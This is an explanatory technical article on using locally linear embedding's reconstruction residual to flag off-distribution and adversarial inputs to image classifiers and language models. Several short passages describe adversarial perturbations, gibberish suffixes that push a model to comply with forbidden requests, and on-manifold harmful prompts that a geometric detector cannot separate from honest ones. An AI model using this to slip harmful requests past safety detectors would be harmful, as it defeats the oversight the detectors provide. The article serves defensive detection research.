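# Locally linear reconstruction error as a detector of off-distribution and adversarial inputs

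## Unusual inputs, adversarial inputs and the idea of a data manifold

Locally linear reconstruction error measures how poorly a data point's nearest neighbours can reproduce it. It comes from locally linear embedding, which Roweis and Saul (2000) introduced in *Nonlinear Dimensionality Reduction by Locally Linear Embedding* to represent complicated data, such as photographs of faces, in fewer dimensions. The method approximates each point by a weighted sum of its neighbours, with weights that add up to one. The residual is the difference between the point and this sum. Roweis and Saul used the weights to build the embedding, but the residual can also be used to flag unusual inputs. A detector can store ordinary inputs and measure how far each new input lies from the best approximation that its neighbours in the store can make.

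If the stored examples densely cover the surface on which ordinary data lie, the inputs that set off the alarm are those that lie off that surface. An input on the surface has a small residual, even if it is adversarial. When the stored examples are few and widely spaced, a strange input that falls between them often has a small residual too.

### Images and prompts as points

A grey image is a grid of brightness values. Listed in order, these values are the coordinates of a point in a space with one dimension per pixel. The number of coordinates is called the ambient dimension, D, and is three times as large for a colour image. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli, 2026) uses D = 3,072 for the tiny photographs in CIFAR-10, a standard test collection, and D = 150,528 for the larger ones in ImageNet. Closeness here means straight-line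 distance, which is the square root of the sum of the squared differences between two images' pixel values.

Text is harder to represent as a single point. Roweis and Saul also applied their method to words, describing each of 5,000 words by how often it occurred in each of 31,000 encyclopedia articles, so each word was a point with D = 31,000. A modern language model splits a prompt into tokens (words or fragments of words) and looks up a vector for each one. In Mistral 7B, these vectors have 4,096 coordinates (Robinson, Dey and Chiang, 2025, *Token embeddings violate the manifold hypothesis*). A prompt is then a sequence of points, so to get a single point, researchers often take an activation, the vector of numbers inside the network at a chosen layer. Schulte and Rügamer (2026), in *Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations*, take it at the last token of the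 prompt, because in a model that reads from left to right, only the activation there can depend on the whole prompt. Chen, Kur and colleagues (2026), in *Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection*, take it at the last token of the model's reply. A detector that works on one of these points may not work on the other.

### The manifold hypothesis

A 32 × 32 image with randomly chosen brightness values looks like television static, and practically never like a face. In *Mapping a manifold of perceptual observations*, Tenenbaum (1998) rendered images of a single head at this size, turning it anywhere from −90 to 90 degrees and tilting it by up to 10 degrees either way. Each image has 1,024 coordinates, one per pixel, but the two angles determine all of them, so the images form a curved two-dimensional surface in 1,024-dimensional space.

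A sheet like this is a manifold, a space that looks flat when one zooms in far enough on any point, as the Earth's surface does. Its intrinsic dimension, d, is the number of independent directions available on it, which is 2 for the turning head. The manifold hypothesis generalises from such cases. *Testing the Manifold Hypothesis* (Fefferman, Mitter and Narayanan, 2013) describes it as the hypothesis that high-dimensional data "tend to lie near a low dimensional manifold", typically because physical laws constrain the measurements.

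Because the manifold is curved, straight-line arithmetic works only over short distances. Averaging the images of the head facing left and facing right, pixel by pixel, gives a double exposure that resembles no pose of the head and so lies off the manifold. If the two poses are only one degree apart, the average is close to the pose halfway between them. *Think Globally, Fit Locally* (Saul and Roweis, 2003) therefore requires a "well-sampled" manifold, with examples dense enough, given how sharply the manifold bends, that a point and its neighbours lie close to a flat patch. If the store held only the left-facing and right-facing images, the detector would miss the double exposure, whose residual would be exactly zero because it is half of one image plus half of the other.

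At any one pose, a slight turn changes the pixels in one pattern and a slight tilt changes them in another. Those two patterns and their mixtures are the tangent directions, which run along the sheet. The remaining 1,022 independent directions are normal, or perpendicular, to the sheet. A random change to the pixels is nearly all normal, with on average only d/D of its squared length (about 0.2% here) running along the sheet. Jones and Lanners (2026), in *Computing Diffusion Geometry*, make a similar observation about photographs in general. Changing the background colour can still leave a natural image, while random pixel changes look like noise. With a dense store, the residual is roughly how far an input has moved in normal directions.

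Ordinary data do not lie exactly on the manifold either. In one example, Saul and Roweis slide a 28 × 20 picture of a face around a 59 × 51 background of random noise, with fresh noise for every image. Two numbers specify the face's position, so the underlying manifold has dimension d = 2 in a space of dimension D = 3,009, but the noise pushes every image some way off it. Normal inputs therefore have residuals above zero, so a detector must tolerate some residual before flagging an input.

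Estimators infer d for real photographs from how quickly neighbours accumulate, since there is no list of angles to count. Doubling the radius of a small ball on a d-dimensional manifold multiplies the share of the data inside it by about 2 to the power d. The estimates vary a good deal. *The Intrinsic Dimension of Images and Its Impact on Learning* (2021) puts ImageNet between 26 and 43, while Salvatore and colleagues get roughly 20 for the natural images of a single class. *Intrinsic Dimension Estimation for Radio Galaxy Zoo using Diffusion Models* (2025) cites a newer method that gives 66 for the handwritten digit "1" and 152 for "9". It also cites later work showing that the 2021 approach severely underestimates dimension. It seems unlikely that a handwritten "9" can vary in more ways than a photograph, so much of that gap is probably due to the different methods. Schulte and Rügamer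 show that common neighbour-based estimators underestimate more as the true dimension rises.

So d is well below D, but its value is uncertain by a factor of several. This is a problem for anyone who needs a dense store, because the number of images required grows exponentially with d. Covering the turning head at every ten degrees takes 19 × 3 = 57 images. Covering ten positions along each of 20 directions would take 10^20, though real data may vary so little along some directions that fewer positions would be enough.

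### Is it really a manifold?

Jones and Lanners think the manifold hypothesis is misnamed. Three lines that meet in a Y are one-dimensional but do not form a manifold, because the junction does not look like a line at any scale. They expect most real data to have such branches, and to have more dimensions in some places than in others. Robinson and colleagues tested the input token vectors of four open language models and rejected the hypothesis for all four, because the local dimension changes from token to token. Detectors more often use activations from deeper layers. Schulte and Rügamer add the technically correct point that there are only countably many possible prompts, and a countable set of points has dimension zero.

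The hypothesis may also be too easy to satisfy. *Almost-Isometric Embeddings of Graphs into Riemannian Manifolds* (2026) proves that any finite set of points, with any distances between them, fits almost perfectly onto some smooth two-dimensional surface if there is no limit on how much the surface bends or how many handles it has. Saying that the data lie on a smooth low-dimensional manifold therefore rules out almost nothing about those distances unless we also limit the bending.

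Most of this does not undermine the residual, which relies on a weaker and more local assumption that the data around a typical input are close to flat and have few dimensions, out to the distance of its K nearest neighbours in the store. A branch point violates this assumption only in its own vicinity. Separate manifolds for separate classes, which Schulte and Rügamer consider well supported for images, do not violate it as long as the neighbours come from the same manifold. The theorem about freely bending surfaces is a more serious concern, because a surface that bends sharply between one stored example and the next is not close to flat over that distance.

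### Two things called a learned manifold

The true manifold is unknown except in toy cases, so a detector has to use a substitute. Researchers use the term "learned manifold" for two different substitutes, and Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2018) use both in *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization*. For handwritten characters, they take 50 nearest neighbours from the clean data, fit a flat subspace through them, and measure an altered image's distance from it. The learned manifold in this case is a set of reference points with a local plane at each place, and the locally linear residual is based on the same kind of substitute.

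Researchers also train a generative network that turns a short code into an image, and treat all the images it can produce as the manifold. In this sense the manifold is a learned space of features in which a small move changes the image in some meaningful way. People use "data manifold" just as loosely for the activations of a classifier or a language model.

One can combine the two senses by storing activations instead of pixels and computing the residual among them. The network's features then determine which inputs count as neighbours. This may help a great deal, but if the network maps two very different images to nearly the same activation, no residual computed from activations can tell them apart.

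### Four kinds of input

An off-distribution input comes from a different source than the one that produced the store. An adversarial input is one that somebody designed to make a model err or break its rules. *Anomalous Instance Detection in Deep Learning* (Bulusu, Kailkhura and colleagues, 2020) separates the two by intent. Unintentional anomalies arise independently of the model that receives them, while attackers design intentional ones around that model. A geometric detector measures distance, not harm or intent, so it needs each of these categories divided further.

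Many off-distribution inputs are harmless. For example, the person in the face photographs might put on sunglasses, or someone might ask for a cake recipe in Welsh when all the stored prompts are in English. Chen and colleagues warn that a detector fitted to safe data may give high scores to harmless inputs that the data under-represent. Other off-distribution inputs are harmful even though nobody has attacked the model, such as an image of an overturned lorry in front of a driverless car or a blunt request for nerve-gas instructions. The residual may be large in all four cases, so a large residual doesn't show whether an input is harmful.

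The best-known adversarial images lie off the manifold, as Stutz and colleagues found. To make one, an attacker adds a faint, noise-like pattern to a photograph of a panda, for example, and adjusts the pattern until a classifier labels the image "gibbon". Salvatore and colleagues follow a common rule that no pixel may change by more than 8/255 of the full brightness range, which is often too little for a person to see. A comparable prompt would be a forbidden request followed by a string of gibberish that an automated search has found to make the model comply.

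Adversarial inputs on the manifold look like ordinary data. Stutz and colleagues show a handwritten "8" without its tail and a pullover without its collar, which a person still recognizes but the classifier mislabels. Their definition requires the original label to remain the most probable one under the true data distribution. If a "5" is altered until it is more likely a "6", a classifier that answers "6" is correct, and the input is not adversarial.

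A poisoner could ask, in the words of a worried parent, how much of a common medicine would be dangerous for a child. If the text exactly matches an honest question, no score that depends on the text alone can separate the two. The distinction is less clear for prompts in general, because a prompt has no true label as a handwritten digit does. Chen and colleagues, for instance, group attacks from eight different algorithms into a single category.

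### Scores, thresholds and false alarms

An anomaly score, such as the residual, is a number that tends to be larger for unusual inputs. A detector can use the score by flagging every input that scores above a chosen threshold. A false alarm is a normal input that gets flagged.

Suppose we score ten inputs. The six normal ones score 1, 2, 2, 3, 4 and 9, where the 9 belongs to a good photograph in a pose that the store barely covers. The four anomalous ones score 5, 6, 7 and 10. A threshold of 4.5 catches all four anomalies but also flags one of the six normal inputs, a false alarm rate of 17%. Raising the threshold to 9.5 removes the false alarm but misses three of the four anomalies.

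AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the probability that a random anomalous input scores higher than a random normal one, with ties counting half. It doesn't require a fixed threshold. The example has 4 × 6 = 24 pairs of one anomalous and one normal input. The anomalies at 5, 6 and 7 each score higher than five of the six normal inputs, and the anomaly at 10 scores higher than all six, so the AUROC is (3 × 5 + 6)/24 = 21/24 = 0.875. Random scoring would give 0.5, and perfect separation would give 1.

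TPR at 5% FPR (the true positive rate at a 5% false positive rate) is a stricter measure. It is the share of anomalies caught when the threshold is set so that at most 5% of normal inputs are flagged. With six normal inputs, even one false alarm exceeds 5%, so the threshold must be 9 or above, and only the anomaly at 10 is caught. The same ten scores have an AUROC of 0.875 but a TPR of only 25%, because of one odd but normal photograph. Even a 5% false positive rate is high, since a service that handles a million ordinary prompts a day would raise 50,000 false alarms.

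## How locally linear embedding rebuilds a point from its neighbours

In one example, Roweis and Saul used locally linear embedding (LLE) to map 2,000 photographs of the same face onto a plane. Each photograph is a point with D = 560 pixel values, and photographs with similar poses and expressions end up close together on the plane. LLE first finds each point's K nearest neighbours, then finds the weights that best rebuild the point from those neighbours. A detector can stop there, but to draw the map, LLE also finds positions on the plane that the same weights rebuild as well as possible.

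### Choosing the neighbours

In the simplest version, the neighbours are the K stored points nearest in straight-line distance. Saul and Roweis also allow other rules, such as using every point within a fixed radius. They used K = 4 for the face sliding across a noisy background and K = 24 for 15,960 colour images of lips. K must be larger than the intrinsic dimension d, because K points span a flat patch of at most K − 1 dimensions. If K is too large, the neighbours come from parts of the manifold that have curved away.

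Saul and Roweis tried twelve values of K between 5 and 60 on an S-shaped sheet, and the map was reliable over a wide range in the middle. This is weaker evidence about the residual, which depends directly on K. Without a regulariser, each extra neighbour can only lower the residual or leave it unchanged, because it gives the reconstruction more freedom. This affects newer versions such as the adaptive LLE in *A general framework for adaptive nonparametric dimensionality reduction* (2025), which chooses K separately for each point so that the data are spread roughly evenly within each neighbourhood. Its reconstructions may well be more accurate, but a residual from 8 neighbours is not directly comparable with one from 30.

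### Weights that sum to one

Call the point to be rebuilt x, its neighbours η₁ to η_K, and their weights w₁ to w_K. LLE chooses the weights that minimise the squared error

ε = |x − Σⱼ wⱼηⱼ|², subject to Σⱼ wⱼ = 1.

The residual r(x) is the square root of the smallest possible ε. The original cost function sums ε over all the stored points, but each point has its own weights, so one can solve for each point separately. *Mathematical Programming in Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence* (Dong, 2026) classifies this step as a quadratic program because the cost is quadratic in the weights and the constraint is linear. The cost is also convex, so any local minimum is a global one. The same store and settings will therefore give the same residual, which isn't guaranteed for a score that depends on training a neural network from a random start.

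A small example shows why the weights have to sum to one. Let the neighbours be (0, 0) and (2, 0), and let the query, the point to be rebuilt, be (0.5, 1). The best reconstruction is (0.5, 0), directly below the query, so the residual is 1. Now add 10 to the second coordinate of all three points, which leaves their arrangement the same. Without the constraint, weights of 0.85 and 0.25, which sum to 1.1, would rebuild the new query (0.5, 11) exactly from (0, 10) and (2, 10), and the residual would drop to zero. If the weights have to sum to one, the residual stays at 1.

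Adding a vector c to the query and to every neighbour changes the error vector by c − Σⱼ wⱼc, which is zero when the weights sum to one, so the best weights stay the same. Rotating all the points or scaling them by the same factor doesn't change the best weights either, but this follows from the form of the cost, not from the sum-to-one constraint.

Shifting, rotating or rescaling the data leaves the weights unchanged. Shifts and rotations also leave the residual unchanged, but rescaling changes it in proportion because it is a distance. Recording brightness from 0 to 255 instead of from 0 to 1 multiplies every residual by 255, so interpreting a residual requires knowing its units.

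Shearing the points, which slides them sideways in proportion to their height, changes the weights. For example, if a shear moves the query from (0.5, 1) to (1.5, 1) and leaves the neighbours in place, the weights change from 0.75 and 0.25 to 0.25 and 0.75. Rescaling each coordinate separately, a common way to prepare data, can also change the weights, as well as the residual and which points are neighbours.

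### The local Gram matrix

Since the weights sum to one, x equals Σⱼ wⱼx, and the error vector is a weighted sum of the differences x − ηⱼ. Squaring its length gives

ε = Σⱼₖ wⱼwₖGⱼₖ, where Gⱼₖ = (x − ηⱼ) · (x − ηₖ).

G is the local Gram matrix, a K × K table of inner products. Its diagonal holds the squared distances from the query to each neighbour. An off-diagonal entry is positive when two neighbours lie in roughly the same direction from the query, and negative when they lie on opposite sides. With K = 12, the 560 pixel values of each face photograph enter the calculation only through a 12 × 12 table.

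Ghojogh, Ghodsi and colleagues (2020), in *Locally Linear Embedding and its Variants*, derive the weights with a Lagrange multiplier λ, the standard device for minimising something under a constraint. They minimise wᵀGw − λ(Σⱼ wⱼ − 1), where w is the column of weights. Setting the derivative to zero gives 2Gw = λ**1**, where **1** is a column of ones, so w must be a multiple of G⁻¹**1**. The constraint then fixes the multiple:

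w = G⁻¹**1** / (**1**ᵀG⁻¹**1**).

Roweis's *LLE Algorithm Pseudocode* finds the weights without computing the inverse of G, by solving the linear system Gv = **1** and dividing v by the sum of its entries. Substituting these weights into the cost gives the squared residual ε = 1/(**1**ᵀG⁻¹**1**), which is the reciprocal of that sum.

In the example, the differences between the query and its neighbours are (0.5, 1) and (−1.5, 1). The squared lengths are 1.25 and 3.25, and the inner product is −0.75 + 1 = 0.25, so

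G = [[1.25, 0.25], [0.25, 3.25]].

The system Gv = **1** is 1.25v₁ + 0.25v₂ = 1 and 0.25v₁ + 3.25v₂ = 1, which gives v₁ = 0.75 and v₂ = 0.25. These already sum to one, so they are the weights. The reconstruction is 0.75 × (0, 0) + 0.25 × (2, 0) = (0.5, 0), and the residual is its distance from (0.5, 1), which is 1.

If the query moves up to (0.5, 2), the matrix becomes [[4.25, 3.25], [3.25, 6.25]] and v becomes (3/16, 1/16). The entries of v sum to 1/4, so the squared residual is 4 and the residual is 2. Dividing v by its sum gives weights of 0.75 and 0.25 again.

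Roweis and Saul's 2000 paper gives a different formula, with inner products measured from the origin instead of from the query. It doesn't work directly for this example, because a neighbour at the origin fills a row of the matrix with zeros and makes the matrix impossible to invert. The 2003 version, used above, avoids this problem.

### A projection onto the affine hull

The affine hull of the neighbours is the set of all their weighted sums with weights that add up to one. For two neighbours, it is the whole line through them, including the parts beyond either end. For three neighbours that are not in a line, it is the plane through them. The best reconstruction is the point in the hull closest to the query, where the perpendicular from the query meets the hull. The weights give the position of this point, and the residual is the length of the perpendicular.

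This is why the weights were the same for the queries at heights 1 and 2, which both project onto (0.5, 0). LLE keeps the weights and discards the height, which is what a detector measures. It would therefore give an off-manifold photograph the same place on the map as its projection.

In *K-Local Hyperplane and Convex Distance Nearest Neighbor Algorithms*, Vincent and Bengio use the same distance to modify the nearest-neighbour classifier. *Manifold based local classifiers* explains that sparse samples in a high-dimensional space leave holes where a class has few or no examples, so the nearest stored example may belong to the wrong class. Measuring the distance to the affine hull of the class members nearest the input fills in these holes. Unlike a classifier, which only has to find the class with the smallest distance, a detector has to decide whether a single distance is large.

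### The regulariser

The formula fails when G has no inverse, as happens when the reconstruction is perfect. If the query is at (1, 0), midway between the two neighbours, then G = [[1, −1], [−1, 1]] and Gv = **1** has no solution. The residual is zero, so the formula would require the entries of v to sum to 1/0, which is undefined.

G also has no inverse if the store contains the same photograph twice and both copies are neighbours. The weights are then ambiguous, because the two copies can split their combined weight in any proportion. The residual is still well defined, because all of these weights give the same closest point of the hull.

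The problem is more serious when K is larger than D, because the affine hull of the neighbours then generally fills the whole space and every input has a residual of zero. The weights may also not be unique. Saul and Roweis give the example of a point in the middle of a diamond with a neighbour at each of the four corners. Half of one corner plus half of the opposite corner rebuilds the point exactly, and so does a quarter of each of the four. Photographs have far more pixels than the number of neighbours anyone would use, so K > D is mostly a problem for toy data and heavily compressed features.

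The remedy is to add a small number to every diagonal entry of G before solving. Saul and Roweis add (Δ²/K) × Tr(G), where Δ is much smaller than one and Tr(G), the trace, is the sum of the diagonal entries. They used Δ = 0.1 for their synthetic surfaces. Roweis's pseudocode adds about 0.001 × Tr(G) instead, as does the function *sklearn.manifold.locally_linear_embedding* in the Python library scikit-learn by default. With Δ = 0.1, the two rules add the same amount when K = 10.

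Adding a number α to the diagonal is equivalent to minimising ε + αΣⱼ wⱼ², which penalises large weights. According to Carnegie Mellon University's lecture notes *Nonlinear Dimensionality Reduction I* (2009), the original problem returns as α goes to zero, and all the weights become equal as α goes to infinity. In the diamond, the penalty selects the solution with four equal weights.

Scaling α by the trace keeps the weights invariant to scale, because enlarging all the points by a factor of 10 multiplies both G and α by 100. The code in the lecture notes uses a fixed α of 0.01 when the matrix can't be inverted, so its weights can depend on the units of the data.

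For the query at (0.5, 1), Tr(G) is 4.5, so Δ = 0.1 adds 0.0225 to the diagonal. The weights change to 0.747 and 0.253, and the residual rises by about 0.002%. The trace grows as the query moves away from its neighbours, which pulls the weights further towards equality. At (0.5, 10) they are 0.67 and 0.33, but the residual is only about 0.01% too large.

The regulariser matters much more when a good fit needs large weights. Suppose the store has a third neighbour at (1, 0.1), slightly above the line through the other two, perhaps because of noise. The three neighbours span the whole plane, so they can rebuild (0.5, 1) exactly, but only with weights of −4.25, −4.75 and 10. The last weight magnifies the third neighbour's offset of 0.1 tenfold. With 0.001 × Tr(G) on the diagonal, the residual is 0.44, and with Δ = 0.1 it is 0.71. The same input can therefore score anywhere from 0 to 0.71, depending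 on a setting the user may never have checked.

Ghojogh and colleagues argue that the weights do not explode, because the solution has a closed form. That seems wrong. If we give the query a third coordinate of 1 and the three neighbours a third coordinate of 0, G has an inverse, but the closed form still gives weights of −4.25, −4.75 and 10. The weights stay small because of the regulariser, or because the neighbours are well spread out.

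Opinions also differ on how much the choice of regulariser matters. Lecture notes from Carnegie Mellon University describe LLE's results as "often fairly insensitive" to it, but Wu and Wu (2017), in *Think globally, fit locally under the Manifold Setup*, prove that with a poorly chosen regulariser, the way the surface bends in the surrounding space distorts what LLE recovers, even with unlimited data. Both sources are discussing the map. For the residual, the examples above suggest that the regulariser hardly matters when the weights are moderate but matters a great deal when they are not, so anyone who publishes residuals should state the regulariser along with K.

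With a regulariser, the sum of the entries of v no longer gives the squared residual, so one has to rebuild the point with the new weights and measure its distance from the original.

### Non-negative weights and limited rank

Saul and Roweis describe two other ways to restrain the weights. One, the convex variant, requires every weight to be zero or more, so each lies between 0 and 1 and the reconstruction stays inside the convex hull, the bounded region between the neighbours. These weights have no simple formula, but standard quadratic programming software finds them with modest extra computation.

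The convex variant gives a different residual when the query lies beyond the end of the neighbours. With the original two neighbours and a query at (5, 1), the ordinary method extends the line and rebuilds (5, 0) with weights of −1.5 and 2.5, so the residual is 1. Non-negative weights can get no closer than (2, 0), so the residual is √10, or about 3.16. The choice of variant therefore affects which off-distribution inputs go undetected. The convex variant also raises the residual of normal inputs at the edge of the data, where Saul and Roweis point out that negative weights may be helpful.

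They suggest plotting a histogram of the ordinary weights, and choosing different neighbours or switching to the convex variant for points whose weights are very large. They found no such weights in their own data, and did not find the convex constraint especially necessary for well-sampled data. But they were judging maps of ordinary images, and an attacker's image might need much larger weights.

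When d is known or assumed, the rank-limited variant projects the neighbours onto the d-dimensional subspace in which they vary most before solving for the weights. This discards directions that reflect noise, such as the third neighbour's offset of 0.1. Saul and Roweis used this variant on 11,000 handwritten digits of 16 × 16 pixels, with K = 18 and d = 8. They consider it far better than reducing K to get the same rank, presumably because all 18 neighbours still help determine the eight directions.

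Saul and Roweis take the subspace from the leading eigenvectors of G, which contains differences measured from the point being rebuilt. This works well for a stored point surrounded by its neighbours. For a query far from the surface, all the differences share the same large offset, which can become one of the leading directions. It is safer for a detector to measure the neighbours' variation around their average. The residual is then the distance from the query to the d-dimensional plane that best fits the neighbours, which is the local PCA residual.

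The table gives the results for the query (0.5, 1) with all three neighbours. The last row uses d = 1 and measures variation around the neighbours' average.

| Method | Weight on (0, 0) | Weight on (2, 0) | Weight on (1, 0.1) | Residual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No regulariser | −4.25 | −4.75 | 10 | 0 |
| Regulariser of 0.001 × Tr(G) | −2.05 | −2.55 | 5.60 | 0.44 |
| Regulariser with Δ = 0.1 | −0.70 | −1.19 | 2.89 | 0.71 |
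| Non-negative weights | 0.41 | 0 | 0.59 | 0.95 |
| Rank limited to 1 | 0.58 | 0.08 | 0.33 | 0.97 |

### The map, and a second "reconstruction error"

To draw the map, LLE keeps all the weights fixed and looks for new coordinates Yᵢ, one set for each stored point, that minimise the embedding cost

Φ = Σᵢ |Yᵢ − Σⱼ WᵢⱼYⱼ|²,

where Wᵢⱼ is the weight of point j in the reconstruction of point i. Placing every point at the origin would make Φ zero, so LLE also requires the coordinates to average zero, to have unit variance and to be uncorrelated. The solution comes from the eigenvectors of (I − W)ᵀ(I − W) with the smallest eigenvalues, leaving out one that is the same for every point. For the lip images, computing twenty eigenvectors took Saul and Roweis about two and a half hours on a high-end workstation. A detector can skip all of this.

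People call both ε and Φ the "reconstruction error", although they measure different things. The input-space residual, which comes from ε, is the distance between one input and its reconstruction, in the units of the data. Φ measures how well the weights fit the map, summed over all stored points. The original inputs affect Φ only through the weights. If a stored point moves from (0.5, 1) to (0.5, 2) and all the weights stay the same, its residual doubles but Φ doesn't change.

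This mistake is easy to make with standard software. The locally linear embedding function in scikit-learn returns `squared_error`, which its documentation defines as the squared size of Y − WY, or Φ. The `reconstruction_error_` attribute of the `LocallyLinearEmbedding` class is likewise a single number for the whole embedding. Neither is an anomaly score. The class's `transform` method accepts new points but returns only their map coordinates, so a user who wants a residual has to find the neighbours, solve for the weights and measure the distance in separate code.

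### Rebuilding a point that was not in the store

So far, LLE has rebuilt only stored points. Rerunning the algorithm for each new input would be slow, so Saul and Roweis give a shortcut. For a new input x, they find its K nearest neighbours among the stored inputs, compute the weights that best rebuild x from them, and apply those weights to the neighbours' map coordinates. The residual of x can be computed as soon as the weights are known. Ghojogh and colleagues write out this residual for test points and specify that test points never serve as each other's neighbours. This matters for a detector, because otherwise a batch of similar attacks could rebuild one another.

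According to Saul and Roweis, the shortcut needs access to the entire store, and its output can jump when a small movement of the query changes the set of neighbours. The residual shares both drawbacks. Suppose K = 2 and the stored points are (0, 0), (2, 0) and (4, 2). As a query moves right along the line y = 1, its neighbours are the first two points until it reaches (2, 1), and its residual is 1. Just past (2, 1), the point (4, 2) replaces (0, 0) and the residual drops to 0.71, so two almost identical inputs can fall on opposite sides of a threshold.

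To test the shortcut, Saul and Roweis ran LLE on 5,500 handwritten digits, mapped another 5,500 and used the map coordinates to recognise them. With only a few coordinates, the error rates were much lower than with principal component analysis, the standard linear method. The advantage disappeared as the number of coordinates approached K = 18. The experiment shows that the weights carry useful information about unseen digits, but it doesn't test whether a large residual identifies a non-digit input.

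Saul and Roweis list outlier detection among the tasks that might benefit from a better representation of the data, but they did not try the residual as an outlier score in either the 2000 or the 2003 paper. In the 2003 introduction, they associate judging the novelty of future observations with a different goal, density estimation, which means learning how probable each input is. LLE does not estimate this. A residual of 1 is a distance, and by itself it doesn't show how often ordinary inputs lie that far from their neighbours' hull.

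## Turning the residual into an alarm for new inputs

One can determine what counts as a large residual by measuring residuals on ordinary inputs that are not in the store. The full detector then works as follows.

1. Collect clean reference data, and split them into a store of n points and a smaller held-out set.
2. Choose the space in which to measure distance (pixels, the features of a trained network, or the activations at one layer), and turn every reference input into a point in it.
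3. For a new input x, find its K nearest neighbours in the store.
4. Solve for the weights, summing to one, that best rebuild x from those neighbours.
5. Rebuild x with these weights and take the residual r(x).
6. Normalise the residual to allow for how large residuals usually are in that part of the space.
7. Raise the alarm if the result exceeds a threshold, chosen beforehand by running steps 3 to 6 on the held-out set.

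If the held-out set has 999 inputs and the target false positive rate is 5%, the threshold is the 950th smallest held-out score. A new clean input is equally likely to take any of the 1,000 ranks among them, and only the top 50 ranks lie above the threshold, so it sets off a false alarm with probability 5%. This assumes that new clean inputs come from the same source as the held-out ones, but it assumes nothing about the shape of the manifold. Rarer false alarms require more held-out data. With 999 inputs, one can't guarantee a rate below 0.1%, which would still produce many false alarms in a service with millions of users.

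The choice of feature space matters a great deal. In *Unsupervised Novelty Detection in Pretrained Representation Space with Locally Adapted Likelihood Ratio*, Ahmadian, Ding and colleagues (2024) looked for unfamiliar kinds of bird, flower, food and tissue using the 768 features of a vision transformer trained on ImageNet without labels. Training the network further on the normal images raised the average AUROC of the plain kNN distance from 0.681 to 0.788, with no change to the score. They also estimated that the local dimension of the features was far below 768 in all four collections, which is encouraging for using the residual.

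For language models, Chen and colleagues prefer the features of a sparse autoencoder to raw activations. A sparse autoencoder is a network that rewrites an activation as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. Typically, it turns 4,096 activation values into 16,384 feature values, of which only about 100 are nonzero. Chen and colleagues consider it hopeless to look for local sparsity in the raw activations, because each coordinate mixes many concepts. This objection applies less to the residual, which requires the data to be locally flat but doesn't require the flat directions to line up with the coordinates.

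### Leaving a reference point out of its own neighbourhood

If there is too little data for a held-out set, the detector can be calibrated on the store itself, provided each reference point is removed from the store while its own residual is computed. Otherwise, the nearest stored point to a stored photograph is the photograph itself, at distance zero, and a weight of one on it and zero on the others rebuilds it perfectly. Every calibration residual would then be zero, as would the threshold, and the detector would flag practically every new input. *A Robust Autoencoder Ensemble-Based Approach for Anomaly Detection in Text* (2024) also leaves each point out of its own reconstruction when it uses LLE weights to train an autoencoder on text.

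If the store is a random sample, leaving out each point in turn is a fair test, because it treats the point as a new input to a store of n − 1 points. The test is not fair if the store contains near copies. The face pictures that Saul and Roweis used were frames from a film, so most of them probably have near copies just before and after. If only one frame is left out, its near copies stay in the store, and the threshold comes out too low for a new film of the same person. Leaving out the whole clip would be safer.

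A store thinned to even spacing has the opposite problem. For example, a store might hold six points evenly spaced around a circle of radius 1, with K = 2. When we leave out one point, its two neighbours are far apart and its residual is 0.5. But a new input on the circle falls between two adjacent points and its residual is at most 0.134, so the threshold would be too high.

### Why raw residuals are not comparable

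In the circle example, adjacent stored points are 1 apart. The residual of an ordinary input reaches its maximum, 0.134, halfway between two of them, because the circle bulges beyond the straight line joining them. If the stored points were 0.1 apart, the maximum would be only 0.00125. So if a store covers one part of the data densely and another sparsely, equally ordinary inputs can have residuals that differ by a factor of a hundred.

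A single threshold works badly in both parts. If it is high enough to accept ordinary inputs in the sparse part, an input in the dense part can stray a hundred times further than normal without triggering the alarm. The 5% false positive rate also holds only on average. If a tenth of ordinary inputs come from the sparse part and they cause all the false alarms, the detector flags half of the ordinary inputs in that part.

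Reconstruction error can also vary among normal inputs for reasons other than uneven density. In *ARES*, Goodge, Hooi and colleagues (2022) found this problem in autoencoders, networks that compress an input into a short code and then rebuild the input from it. The usual anomaly score is the squared distance between the input and the rebuilt version. In an autoencoder trained on all ten handwritten digits, an error of 0.06 was high for a "1" or a "9" but low for a "2" or an "8". Errors also varied among drawings of the same digit.

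### Dividing by the local neighbour distance

One correction is to measure the residual relative to the local spacing of the data. *Novelty Detection with GAN* (2018) applies this idea to the kNN distance, dividing an input's distance to its neighbours by those neighbours' distance to their own neighbours. An input 2 units from its neighbours scores 2 if those neighbours are 1 unit from their own neighbours, and 0.2 if they are 10 units away.

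Dividing the residual by the distance between the neighbours gives a score that keeps growing as the residual grows. The detector has already computed the input's average distance to its K neighbours, but the residual can never exceed that average, so dividing by it gives a score of at most 1. For example, with neighbours at (0, 0) and (2, 0), dividing by the average distance gives 0.68 for a query at (0.5, 1) and 0.99 for one at (0.5, 10), and moving the query further up barely changes the score. Dividing by the distance between the neighbours, which is 2, gives 0.5 and 5.

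Even the better divisor corrects the residual only partly. On the circle, dividing by the spacing gives 0.0125 in the dense part and 0.134 in the sparse part, still an elevenfold difference, because the bulge grows with the square of the spacing. Division can make the scores less reliable if most of the residual comes from camera noise. The noise doesn't depend on how many similar pictures the store has, so dividing by a small spacing inflates the scores of ordinary inputs in dense regions.

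### Subtracting the neighbours' typical error

Goodge and colleagues instead compare an input's error with the errors of similar inputs. After training the autoencoder, they save the code and the error of every training example. For a new input x, they find the k training examples with the nearest codes (k = 10 in the main experiments) and compute

local score(x) = e(x) − median of e over the k neighbours,

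where e is the squared autoencoder error. They use the median because a few extreme neighbours affect it less than they affect the mean. By their reading, an error of 0.1 is anomalous if the neighbours average 0.02 but normal if they average 0.06.

The same correction works for the locally linear residual. The detector computes each stored point's residual once, leaving that point out of its own neighbourhood, and saves the result. A new input's score is its residual minus the median saved residual of its K neighbours.

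ARES also adds a second score, the local outlier factor, weighted by one half. It compares how crowded the surroundings of the input and its neighbours are, and is meant to catch anomalies with small errors. Goodge and colleagues give the example of a factory that is silent at weekends, where even slight activity on a Sunday is suspicious but adds little to the error.

When nine digits were normal and the tenth was anomalous, ARES raised the autoencoder's AUROC from 0.800 to 0.933. When only one digit was normal, there was less variation to correct for, and the AUROC rose only from 0.970 to 0.979. On pictures of clothing with one normal class, the AUROC fell from 0.923 to 0.916. The large gain with nine normal digits probably came more from the density score than from the subtraction, since the density score on its own generally did better when the normal data had several classes.

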